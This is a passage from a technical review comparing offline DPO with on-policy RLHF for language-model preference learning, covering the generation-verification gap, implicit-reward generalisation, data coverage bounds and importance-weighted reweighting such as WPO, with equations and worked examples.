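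They also considered whether reward models are better than policies at learning from varied data. They built a narrow dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. An on-policy round starting from the DPO model still improved it, but a round starting from the fine-tuned model only roughly matched offline DPO. The stored responses had come from the fine-tuned model, so that round mostly replaced GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's estimates of them. That offline DPO roughly matched a first on-policy round is encouraging for a developer whose fixed dataset contains responses from the starting model.

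The last explanation they examine is that separate reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They find that this is true but needs its own explanation. On held-out pairs from the dataset, global reward models fit best, local ones next, and DPO's implicit rewards worst. The order was the same in best-of-N selection, where the policy generates N responses and the reward model picks one, and became clearer as N grew. So the global reward model already had an advantage on familiar kinds of response, despite sharing its starting checkpoint and training data with the others.

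### Judging may be simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour the generation-verification gap as the explanation. For many problems, it is easier to check an answer than to produce one.

They give the example of a maze. To judge routes, a reward model only needs to learn that a good route reaches the goal without passing through a wall, and comparisons between successful and failed routes are enough to teach it this. A policy has to choose the right direction at every cell, so learning directly from comparisons requires data that show which direction is right at each one. In a maze with 100 cells, that could mean learning 100 choices instead of one rule. Once the reward model has learned the rule, reinforcement learning can find the right directions by trying routes and checking them against the reward model, without further comparisons.

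In this account, the reward model learned from the data belongs to a small set of simple reward functions, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$, so the second stage can return only a policy that is optimal for one of them. Direct fitting must search all policies, including many that are optimal only for very complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues conclude that the two-stage procedure needs less data.

This account is consistent with the equivalence theorems, but it assumes something about how neural networks learn. When reward models and policies can express the same functions, there are as many possible reward models as policies, so the account depends on training favouring simple functions and needing fewer examples to find them. A preference for accurate, short summaries may be simple when written as a score for a finished text but complicated as a probability for every next word. Swamy and colleagues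 support this assumption with earlier work on deep learning, but do not measure the complexity of their own models directly.

Indirect evidence suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. In best-of-N selection, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did not do noticeably better.

### Two tests that could have refuted it

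If the advantage comes from the generation-verification gap, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks.

In one experiment, the model had to summarise each post in two words. Choosing so few tokens takes little planning, so a policy should be about as easy to learn as a reward. A round of on-policy training on top of the DPO model raised the win rate by at most about 1 point.

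The other task made judging harder by using ROUGE-L to label the pairs. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A reward model that predicts this score accurately would have to store the reference summaries, and a policy with the same information could copy them out. The on-policy round brought no improvement on this task. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached the maximum.

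Both results fit the prediction, but they could also have other explanations. Very short responses leave the policy less room to drift from the stored ones, so an explanation based on coverage also implies a smaller gap. On the ROUGE-L task, the reward model could not infer the wording of reference summaries it had no access to, so its labels may have been poor, which would have hurt any method that relied on them.

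Another prediction, still untested, is that the advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine every choice the policy has to make. When Swamy and colleagues trained on increasing fractions of the dataset, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points, which is wider than in the main comparison. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close.

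On this account, an offline method can match on-policy training if it searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that direct fitting over this smaller set would give the same policy as RLHF, provided that RLHF's second stage is exact and the restricted solution corresponds to a simple reward. However, they know of no way to impose the restriction except by fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it. A new loss on the stored pairs would therefore help only if it favoured policies in this set. For tasks with very short outputs, there may be little advantage to recover.

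### Why a policy has more to learn from each pair

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, support part of this account with a more exact description of what DPO has to learn. A reward model only needs to approximate the true reward $r^*$ of a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it needs a value for every partial response. For the last token, this value $q^*$ is the reward itself. For earlier tokens, it is

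$$q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(q^*(s\mid x, y_{\le t})/\beta\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $s$ is the next token as the reference model would choose it.

Suppose a response has an opening and an ending, the reward is 1 for a correct ending and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 1$. The reference model finishes correctly 90% of the time after opening A and 10% of the time after opening B. Then $q^*$ is $\log(0.9e + 0.1) \approx 0.93$ for A and $\log(0.1e + 0.9) \approx 0.16$ for B. A reward model only has to recognise a correct ending. A policy trained with DPO must also learn from the preference pairs that A is the better opening, even though this is a fact about the reference model and not about what people prefer.

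Shi and colleagues show how this can raise the amount of data required. They construct a task with two-token responses, where each token has $d$ features and only $k$ of the first token's features affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, so with $n$ pairs its squared error in predicting reward differences falls roughly as $k\log d/n$. The policy's target also depends on the first token's other features, because they affect what the reference model is likely to write next, so DPO's error cannot fall faster than $d/n$.

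The difference may be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 4% to 8% of features mattered to a fine-tuned reward model. With 4,096 features of which 5% matter, $d$ is about 2.4 times as large as $k\log d$, ignoring the constants the theorem leaves unspecified. The result also depends on an estimator that directly limits the number of active features, which takes a lot of computation. For an estimator that takes less computation, the upper bound on error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Once $n$ is on the order of $d^2$, where the lower bound on DPO's error starts to apply, that upper bound is no better than $d/n$.

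Their experiment is consistent with this. They trained GPT-2 models with 774 million parameters on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. When data were scarce, separate reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did.

### When either model is too limited

Shi and colleagues also drop the assumption that the networks can represent the right answer. They assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, so any remaining gap must come from limits on what the models can represent.

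| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win; they tie if both can express the same rewards |

When the policy has limited capacity, RLHF's advantage comes from how each method uses that capacity. DPO tries to match reward differences across the responses in its training distribution, which Shi and colleagues assume is the reference model's. RLHF directly maximises the value of the responses the policy produces. When the policy cannot do both perfectly, fitting the stored comparisons well may lower the quality of its own responses.

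More on-policy data does not necessarily help DPO here. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO does worse than RLHF, even though it uses a carefully designed sampling scheme and receives new labels from the true preferences. They also construct a case where online DPO beats RLHF, in which neither model can represent the right answer but both can express the same rewards. That advantage partly reflects the new labels, so it is not evidence about the same-data target.

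Small GPT-2 experiments matched the table. RLHF outperformed DPO when Shi and colleagues froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, but DPO did better when they trained the whole policy and only a small part of the reward model. The first comparison again gave RLHF information beyond the shared dataset, since it had access to the model that defined the correct scores.

A larger policy may help a developer working offline, since it is less likely to be limited by capacity. This would fit the slow narrowing of the gap that Tang and colleagues saw in larger models, although a larger policy may also need more preference data. If the available reward model is poor, DPO may already be the better method. This is how Shi and colleagues interpret an early result by Rafailov and colleagues, in which DPO beat PPO trained with a fairly weak reward model.

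### Implicit rewards depend more on exact wording

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) question the idea that implicit rewards are weak because the policy also has to learn to generate good answers, and they give a different reason.

A policy can provably rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its total probability of answering correctly grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.2, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the new policy could rank all responses correctly and still answer correctly only about seven times in a billion.

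Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion parameters to tell valid routes from invalid ones. On new examples, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. However, the policy behind the implicit reward generated no valid routes.

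These results are some evidence against the account favoured by Swamy and colleagues, because the implicit reward learned to judge slightly better even though the gap between judging and producing answers is extreme on this task. They do not refute that account, since the theorem shows that such a policy can exist, not that training will find it from a small dataset, and the experiment covers only one artificial task. The results also show a weakness of offline training, in that a policy can learn everything about judging that the preference pairs contain without producing better answers.

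Razin and colleagues trace the difference in generalisation to the way each reward is computed. An explicit reward model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the hidden representation $h$, and then applies a linear layer. If only that layer is trained, one step on a pair changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

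where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight. The reward rises if the representation of $\bar y$ is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Since these representations tend to capture meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen response should benefit too.

For an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words that would fit in the same place. Training on a chosen response that begins with "yes" can therefore lower the reward of a response that begins with "sure".

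The effect is easiest to see with one-token responses and fixed hidden representations. Each token then has its own trainable weights, and training on a preference pair changes only the weights of its two tokens. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep their original difference in log probability, so their implicit rewards stay equal and accuracy remains at 50%. Under the same conditions, an explicit reward model can rank new tokens correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

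Razin and colleagues also tested longer responses. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. Both kinds ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so training had made the implicit models rank the paraphrases in the wrong order.

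The difference was smaller on more realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. Explicit rewards generally did better on these altered responses, and they also did better on the original ones. On mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well or better. A separate reward model is therefore not always better on unfamiliar data.

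These experiments measure how well reward models rank responses, but they do not compare the policies that result from training. A policy's new answers to the dataset's prompts probably often express similar content in different words, and implicit rewards are weakest on such rewordings. That would explain why a global reward model could improve a DPO policy that had already learned from the same pairs.

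An offline method could recover more of the on-policy advantage under this account than under the other two. Training on stored responses that express the same content in more varied wording might make the implicit reward less dependent on particular tokens. A developer could also rescore the stored responses with an explicit reward model. The policy would then learn from better scores, but only for responses in the dataset.

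## What can no method learn from responses that the dataset does not cover?

Suppose a reference model has three possible responses to a prompt. It generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ 49.5% of the time each and $y_3$ 1% of the time. A developer samples 50 pairs from this model and asks people to judge them. There is a 37% chance that $y_3$ appears in none of the pairs.

If the true reward of $y_3$ is 5 higher than that of the other two responses, the best policy (with $\beta = 1$) produces $y_3$ 60% of the time. If its reward is 5 lower, the best policy produces it less than once in 10,000 samples. The dataset looks the same in both cases, so no loss, reward model or sampling scheme can determine from it which one is true.

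Methods still differ in how they affect the probability of $y_3$. Some leave it near its starting value, while others may raise it by accident. Coverage, the match between the stored responses and those a policy would produce, determines how much harm such an increase can do.

### Three kinds of coverage

Song and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how often a policy gives a response with how often the source of the dataset gives it. They assume the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. If another model wrote them, its probabilities replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the denominators below.

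Global coverage requires that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

The reference model, which is the source of the dataset, must give every possible response with a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$, because some policies always give the same response. In the example above, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 100. For text, it is far larger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{901}$ possible responses of 200 tokens. At least one of them must have a probability of about $10^{-901}$ or less, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least about $10^{901}$.

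Coverage within a KL ball applies the same test to fewer policies, those close to the reference model:

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon} \quad\text{for every } \pi \text{ with } \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The dataset then only has to represent what fairly similar models would write. In the example, a policy with a KL budget of 0.5 can raise the probability of $y_3$ from 1% to about 22%, so $C_{\varepsilon}$ is about 22. With a budget of 4.6, the policy can produce $y_3$ every time, and the constant is again 100.

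A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small constant $C_{\varepsilon}$, because the divergence averages the logarithms of probability ratios. With a KL divergence of at most 5, a policy can give a response 10% of the time even if the reference model gives it $e^{50}$ times less often. Song and colleagues therefore assume separately that $C_{\varepsilon}$ is reasonably small.

Coverage of a single good policy only concerns the best policy, $\pi^*$:

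$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

Here the dataset has to represent good responses well, but it can leave out most of the bad ones. In the example, $C$ is 60 if $y_3$ is much better than the other responses and about 1 if it is much worse. A developer cannot calculate $C$ without already knowing which responses are good.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover one chosen policy, but their method needs pessimism, assuming the worst about responses the data barely cover. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering the best policy alone is not enough for ordinary RLHF.

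### How DPO can fit the data and still fail

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, even when its implicit reward is almost exactly right on the covered responses. Their example has three responses and a reference model that never produces the third. Suppose the reference model produces each of the first two half the time, both have a true reward of 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy is then the reference model.

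A policy whose implicit reward is 0.1 too low on both covered responses gives each of them probability $0.5 \times e^{-0.1} \approx 0.452$. Together they get about 0.905, so the remaining 0.095 must go to the third response.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| DPO policy's implicit reward | −0.1 | −0.1 | infinite |
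| DPO policy's probability | 0.4524 | 0.4524 | 0.0952 |

The mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses is only 0.01. But the KL divergence contains the term $0.0952 \times \log(0.0952/0)$, which is infinite, so the regularised objective is minus infinity for any finite reward on the third response.

More comparisons would not help, because the dataset can only compare the first response with the second, and the policy already has the right difference between their rewards, which is zero. A policy that gave the third response 98% of the time and the others 1% each would have the same DPO loss. The IPO loss has the same weakness, since it fixes the ratio between the first two probabilities but not the probability of the third.

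Earlier counterexamples, including one by Xu and colleagues, relied on large errors in the learned reward or on completely certain preferences. The counterexample by Song and colleagues requires neither, but their theorem shows only that such a policy can satisfy DPO's accuracy condition, not that training from the reference model would produce it.

A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so an infinite KL divergence cannot occur. Song and colleagues have a second construction in which all probabilities are positive. The reference model gives one response with probability $1/n^4$, and the implicit reward is too high by $n$ on that response and correct on all others.

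With $n = 100$, the reference model gives this response once in 100 million attempts. The squared error on it is 10,000, but because it is so rare, the mean squared error is only 0.0001. If $\beta = 1$, the policy gives this response almost every time, because the excess reward multiplies its odds by about $e^{100}$. An implicit reward can therefore have a very small mean squared error over the reference model's responses even when its policy hardly ever gives the responses that the reference model usually gives.

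### What protects RLHF

The reward model in RLHF learns from the same pairs, so it provides no better evidence about the uncovered response. Song and colleagues' separation between the two methods comes from two features of RLHF that do not depend on the data.

Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, since developers commonly clip or normalise them. But DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, can grow without limit as the reference model's probability approaches zero.

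RLHF also measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the policy starts to give a response that the reference model almost never gives, that response turns up in the samples and the penalty rises. DPO compares the two models only on responses in the dataset.

Together these two features keep the policy close to its starting point. The reference model pays no KL penalty, and the policy that maximises the RLHF objective must do at least as well as the reference model does:

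$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{RLHF}}}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]$$

The expected score cannot rise by more than $2R'$, so the KL divergence cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. With $R' = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, RLHF can make a response at most $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times more likely. The once-in-100-million response from the second construction would then appear at most about once in 4,500 attempts.

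Both features are necessary. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unlimited scores could give the third response an infinite reward, and RLHF would then fail on the first example as DPO does.

Their two main theorems limit how far each policy can fall short of the best one. Here $J$ is the true reward minus the KL penalty, and $\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ are the mean squared errors of the implicit reward and the reward model on the reference model's responses:

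$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{2R'/\beta}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}\big)$$

The coverage constant appears because the reward is accurate on the reference model's responses, while $J$ depends on the policy's responses. An error on a response that the reference model rarely gives matters more if the policy gives it more often. For the model in the opening example, with rewards between −0.25 and 0.25 and $\beta = 1$, the KL budget is 0.5 and the coverage constant is 22 for RLHF and 100 for DPO.

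At realistic settings, neither bound gives a useful guarantee. With $R' = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL budget is 100. A policy within that budget can always give a response that has probability $e^{-100}$ under the reference model, so the constant can reach $e^{100}$. The theorems are more useful for comparing the two methods than for predicting how well RLHF will do.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO would have the same kind of guarantee as RLHF if it could choose only among policies within the same KL ball. Nobody can list those policies, but HyPO approximates the restriction with a KL penalty on unlabelled samples.

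### How this fits with the equivalence of DPO and RLHF

The equivalence theorems of Swamy and colleagues hold regardless of coverage. They are compatible with these results because they make a different assumption, that the reward model can represent the same scores as the policy's implicit reward. In the three-response example, the implicit reward of the uncovered response is infinite, which a reward model with bounded scores cannot represent. Without the bound, RLHF could return the same bad policy as DPO.

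Song and colleagues add that claims of equivalence often assume the implicit reward equals the true reward for every possible response, including those not in the dataset. Supervised learning generally gives, at best, a reward that is accurate on average over responses like those in the training data.

### A limit for every method that has only the dataset

A method can avoid the failure in Song and colleagues' example by staying close to the reference model, but this does not help it discover good responses that the reference model rarely gives. Kim, Yun and colleagues, in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a lower bound on the error of any method that learns from $n$ labelled pairs generated by the reference model, which they call the base policy.

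They consider policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base policy, $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ features of the response, and $\theta$ contains one weight per feature. The learner has to find the weights $\theta^*$ of the best policy. A number $R$ limits the size of these weights, and so how far the best policy can be from the base policy.

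Kim and colleagues define coverage through features instead of whole responses. For a sampling policy $\pi$, the constant is the smallest $C$ for which

$$\mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C\cdot\mathbb{V}(\pi)$$

where $\mathbb{V}$ is the covariance matrix of the features. This means that no combination of features varies more than $C$ times as much in the best policy's responses as in the sampled ones. $C_*(R)$ is the worst such constant among sampling policies whose weights are within a distance $R$ of $\theta^*$.

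The proof of the bound uses a base policy that nearly always gives one common response and rarely gives any of $d$ others. The best policy spreads its probability almost evenly over all the responses, with slight differences among the rare ones. Learning is hard because the learner has to estimate those differences from data that rarely includes the rare responses. If $d = 10$ and $R = 10$, each rare response appears only about 2.5 times in 10,000 pairs.

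For large enough $n$, the best possible method has an error on the hardest case of at least

$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\,\sup_{\theta^*}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_1 \;\gtrsim\; d\,\sqrt{\frac{C_*(R)}{n}}$$

The left side is the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, and the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant factor. The coverage constant grows roughly as $e^R$ in this construction. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs, and poor coverage multiplies the number needed for any given error. Kim and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence between the best policy and the learned one cannot fall faster than $C_*(R)/n$.

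This limit applies at all three levels of access to the dataset, because reweighting, a new loss, sampling and self-labelling add no information about preferences. Because it restricts both RLHF and DPO, it cannot explain why RLHF does better when both have the same data.

It is also a worst-case result, and a dataset from a less lopsided base policy may be much easier to learn from.

### How new labels avoid the limit

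Kim and colleagues compare this limit with what iterative DPO can achieve when each round brings $n$ new on-policy pairs and a judge labels them according to the true preferences. If $r_k$ is an upper bound on the distance between the learned weights and the best ones after $k$ rounds, the next bound satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\propto\; \frac{C_*(r_k)}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. As the policy gets closer to the best one, its samples cover that policy better, and the next batch is more informative. In the hard case above, the responses that were rare at first become common after a good update, so the judge sees many of them.

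This process only works if each batch is large enough, with a size of at least about $C_*(R)$. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a level of about $R/\sqrt{n}$, which does not include the coverage constant. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the two approaches need approximately these numbers of labelled pairs:

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C_*(R)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C_*(R)\,\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\Big)$$

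With $R = 10$, $C_*(R) = e^{10}$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the offline requirement is 2.2 million pairs, and the on-policy requirement is about 100,000, spread over about five rounds. These figures leave out constants and factors that depend on the number of features, some of them large, so they only illustrate how the requirements grow. Poor coverage still affects on-policy training at the start, because its first batch also comes from the base policy.

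The theorem does not show that sampling alone helps, because the on-policy learner also receives new labels in every round. Kim and colleagues note that if the judge has different preferences, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead.

A related theorem of theirs, on reward distillation, better matches the situation of a developer who has only a fitted reward model. Reward distillation trains a policy so that the differences between its implicit rewards match those from an existing reward model. More samples and more rounds reduce the other errors, but not the reward model's own error. If the reward model was trained only on a fixed dataset, that error includes its wrong predictions for responses the dataset does not cover.

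Their experiments also use new labels. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the judge. The starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first three rounds, so it was behind off-policy DPO after one round and about 4 points ahead after three.

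In a summarisation experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the offline run made five passes over the pairs from the first on-policy round. Its performance levelled off early and got somewhat worse after the first pass, while the on-policy run kept improving. The theory predicts this result, but the on-policy run had five batches of labels and the offline run had only one.

### When a model can extrapolate

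In the construction behind the lower bound, every response has its own feature, so comparing two responses gives no direct information about a third. But language models share parameters across responses and can generalise from one to another. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's two features. The dataset contains only the first two responses. The table shows the case where the model has learned the difference between their rewards exactly, with $\beta = 1$.

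| Response | Features | In the dataset? | True reward | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | yes | 1 | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| Second | (½, ½) | yes | 5.5 | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| Third | (0, 1) | no | 10 | 33.3% | 98.9% |

The second response is halfway between the first and the third. The comparisons show that it is better than the first by 4.5, so a linear model infers that the third is better by another 4.5. DPO and RLHF both move almost all the probability to a response that the dataset does not contain, and in this case they are right. (Song and colleagues print the reward weights as 10 and 1, which would make the first response the best. The table uses 1 and 10, as their conclusion requires.)

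Both stored responses become less likely, including the one people preferred. Tang and colleagues saw the probability of chosen responses fall in all their experiments. This can happen when a model correctly infers that a response outside the dataset is better, so it is not necessarily a sign of failure.

Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. The 10,000 preference pairs covered only 50 of the responses, not including the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the average log probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response.

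The extrapolation depends on the assumption that the reward is linear. Suppose the three responses are a long summary, a medium one and a very short one. A preference for the medium summary over the long one suggests that shorter is better. Even if people found the very short summary useless, the dataset would be the same, and the linear model would still favour that summary.

Extrapolation also fails when a new response differs in a way that the dataset never tests. Xiong and colleagues use a formula that measures this. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, and let $u$ be the same difference for a new comparison. The uncertainty about the new comparison is

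$$\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i v_i v_i^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the linear example with $\lambda = 1$, the uncertainty about the third response against the second starts at 0.71. After 100 comparisons of the first two responses, it falls to 0.10, because the new comparison involves the same trade-off between the two features.

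Suppose neither stored response has a third feature, such as whether a summary names its source. A fourth response matches the second except that its third feature is ½. The uncertainty about how the fourth response compares with the second starts at 0.5 and stays there no matter how many times people compare the first two responses.

When responses share no features, the model has no basis for extrapolating. Song and colleagues simulated this with 500 separate responses, half of them covered by 10,000 preference pairs. During DPO training, the average probability of the uncovered responses rose, even though the data contained no information about their quality.

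Language models fall somewhere between these cases. Their features are hidden representations that change during training, so a developer can't list what the dataset covers. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend more on exact wording than a separate reward model's scores do, so a reworded answer may be well covered for the reward model but poorly covered for a policy trained with DPO.

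## Can reweighting the stored pairs imitate on-policy sampling?

Training on a fixed dataset suffers from missing responses, and it may also make poor use of the responses the dataset does contain. In the shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues, for example, the policy trained on many pairs at times when it would not have written such responses itself, and it did little better than with ordinary offline training.

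Reweighting is meant to approximate on-policy sampling using only the stored pairs. At each training step, the loss on each pair is multiplied by a weight that is larger the more likely the current policy is to generate both responses. Calculating the weights requires no sampling, because the DPO loss already uses the policy's probabilities for the stored responses.

### Importance weights for preference pairs

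Importance weighting estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. Suppose the reference model wrote the stored responses, and $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair. The average loss over pairs from the current policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w,y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y_w,y_l\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;\ell\right]$$

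The product of the two ratios is the importance weight of the pair. The chance that a rater prefers one response to the other does not depend on which model wrote them, so it cancels out of the weight. (*TIS-DPO* (2024) uses the term "importance sampling" for something else, the weighting of individual tokens within a response.)

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the current policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A developer draws 1,000 pairs of responses from the reference model. The two responses are the same in 380 pairs, and the table shows the other 620.

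| Pair | Number stored | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 300 | 0.4 | 120 |
| A and C | 200 | 1.0 | 200 |
| B and C | 120 | 2.5 | 300 |

The weighted numbers match what 1,000 pairs sampled from the current policy would contain on average. The original judgements still apply, so in this small case reweighting completely replaces on-policy sampling.

### Why exact weights fail on long responses

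The weighted average is correct only on average over many possible datasets, and it may be far off for the one dataset a developer has. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the variance of an estimate from $M$ samples as

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\sum_y \frac{p(y)^2 f(y)^2}{q(y)} - \theta^2\right)$$

where $q$ is the distribution that produced the samples, $p$ is the one of interest, $f$ is the quantity to average and $\theta$ is its true average. The variance is large if $p$ favours a response that $q$ rarely gives. Take the earlier example in which the reference model gives $y_3$ 1% of the time and the best policy gives it 60% of the time. With 50 stored pairs, or 100 responses, the weighted estimate of how often that policy gives $y_3$ has a standard deviation of 60 percentage points.

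For text, the ratios can be much more extreme. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that small differences per token compound over a long response until the ratios span several orders of magnitude. Suppose the policy's log probability has fallen by 0.02 more per token on one pair than on another. If every response has 200 tokens, each pair has 400, so the weights of the two pairs differ by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000.

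A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of pair $i$. It equals the number of pairs when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single pair dominates. If one pair in a dataset of 10,000 has a weight of 10,000 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning on slightly outdated samples, warns that a collapse in effective sample size can make training unstable and cause the reward to collapse too.

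*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a related error bound for reward models trained with importance weights. The bound is proportional to the largest weight. Since the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, doubling the largest weight requires about four times as much data for the same guarantee.

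### WPO's imagined resampling

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a thought experiment instead of the formula above. Their method, Weighted Preference Optimization, treats the dataset as a lookup table of verdicts. Imagine the following procedure:

1. Pick a prompt from the dataset at random.
2. Draw two responses from the current policy.
3. If the dataset contains this pair, keep it with its recorded verdict. Otherwise discard it.
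4. After repeating this indefinitely, train with DPO on the pairs that remain.

Nobody could run this procedure. If the policy's average log probability per token is −0.5, it writes a particular 200-token response about once in $10^{43}$ attempts and a particular pair of such responses about once in $10^{87}$. But the outcome is easy to calculate. Each stored pair would turn up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so training can use every stored pair once and multiply its loss by that product:

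$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

with $w(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Training recalculates the weights as the policy changes but treats them as constants when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, the policy could reduce the loss simply by making the stored responses less likely.

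Unlike an importance weight, this weight is not divided by the response's probability under the model that wrote it. Ackermann and colleagues point out that it is a correct off-policy correction only if that model gave every response equal probability. In the example with A, B and C, the WPO weights are 0.06 for A and B, 0.10 for A and C, and 0.15 for B and C. If the dataset contained each pair once, these weights would give the on-policy proportions of about 19%, 32% and 48%. With the 300, 200 and 120 pairs that the reference model produced, they give 32%, 36% and 32%. These are closer to the on-policy proportions than the unweighted 48%, 32% and 19%, but they still overcount the pairs that the reference model produced most often.

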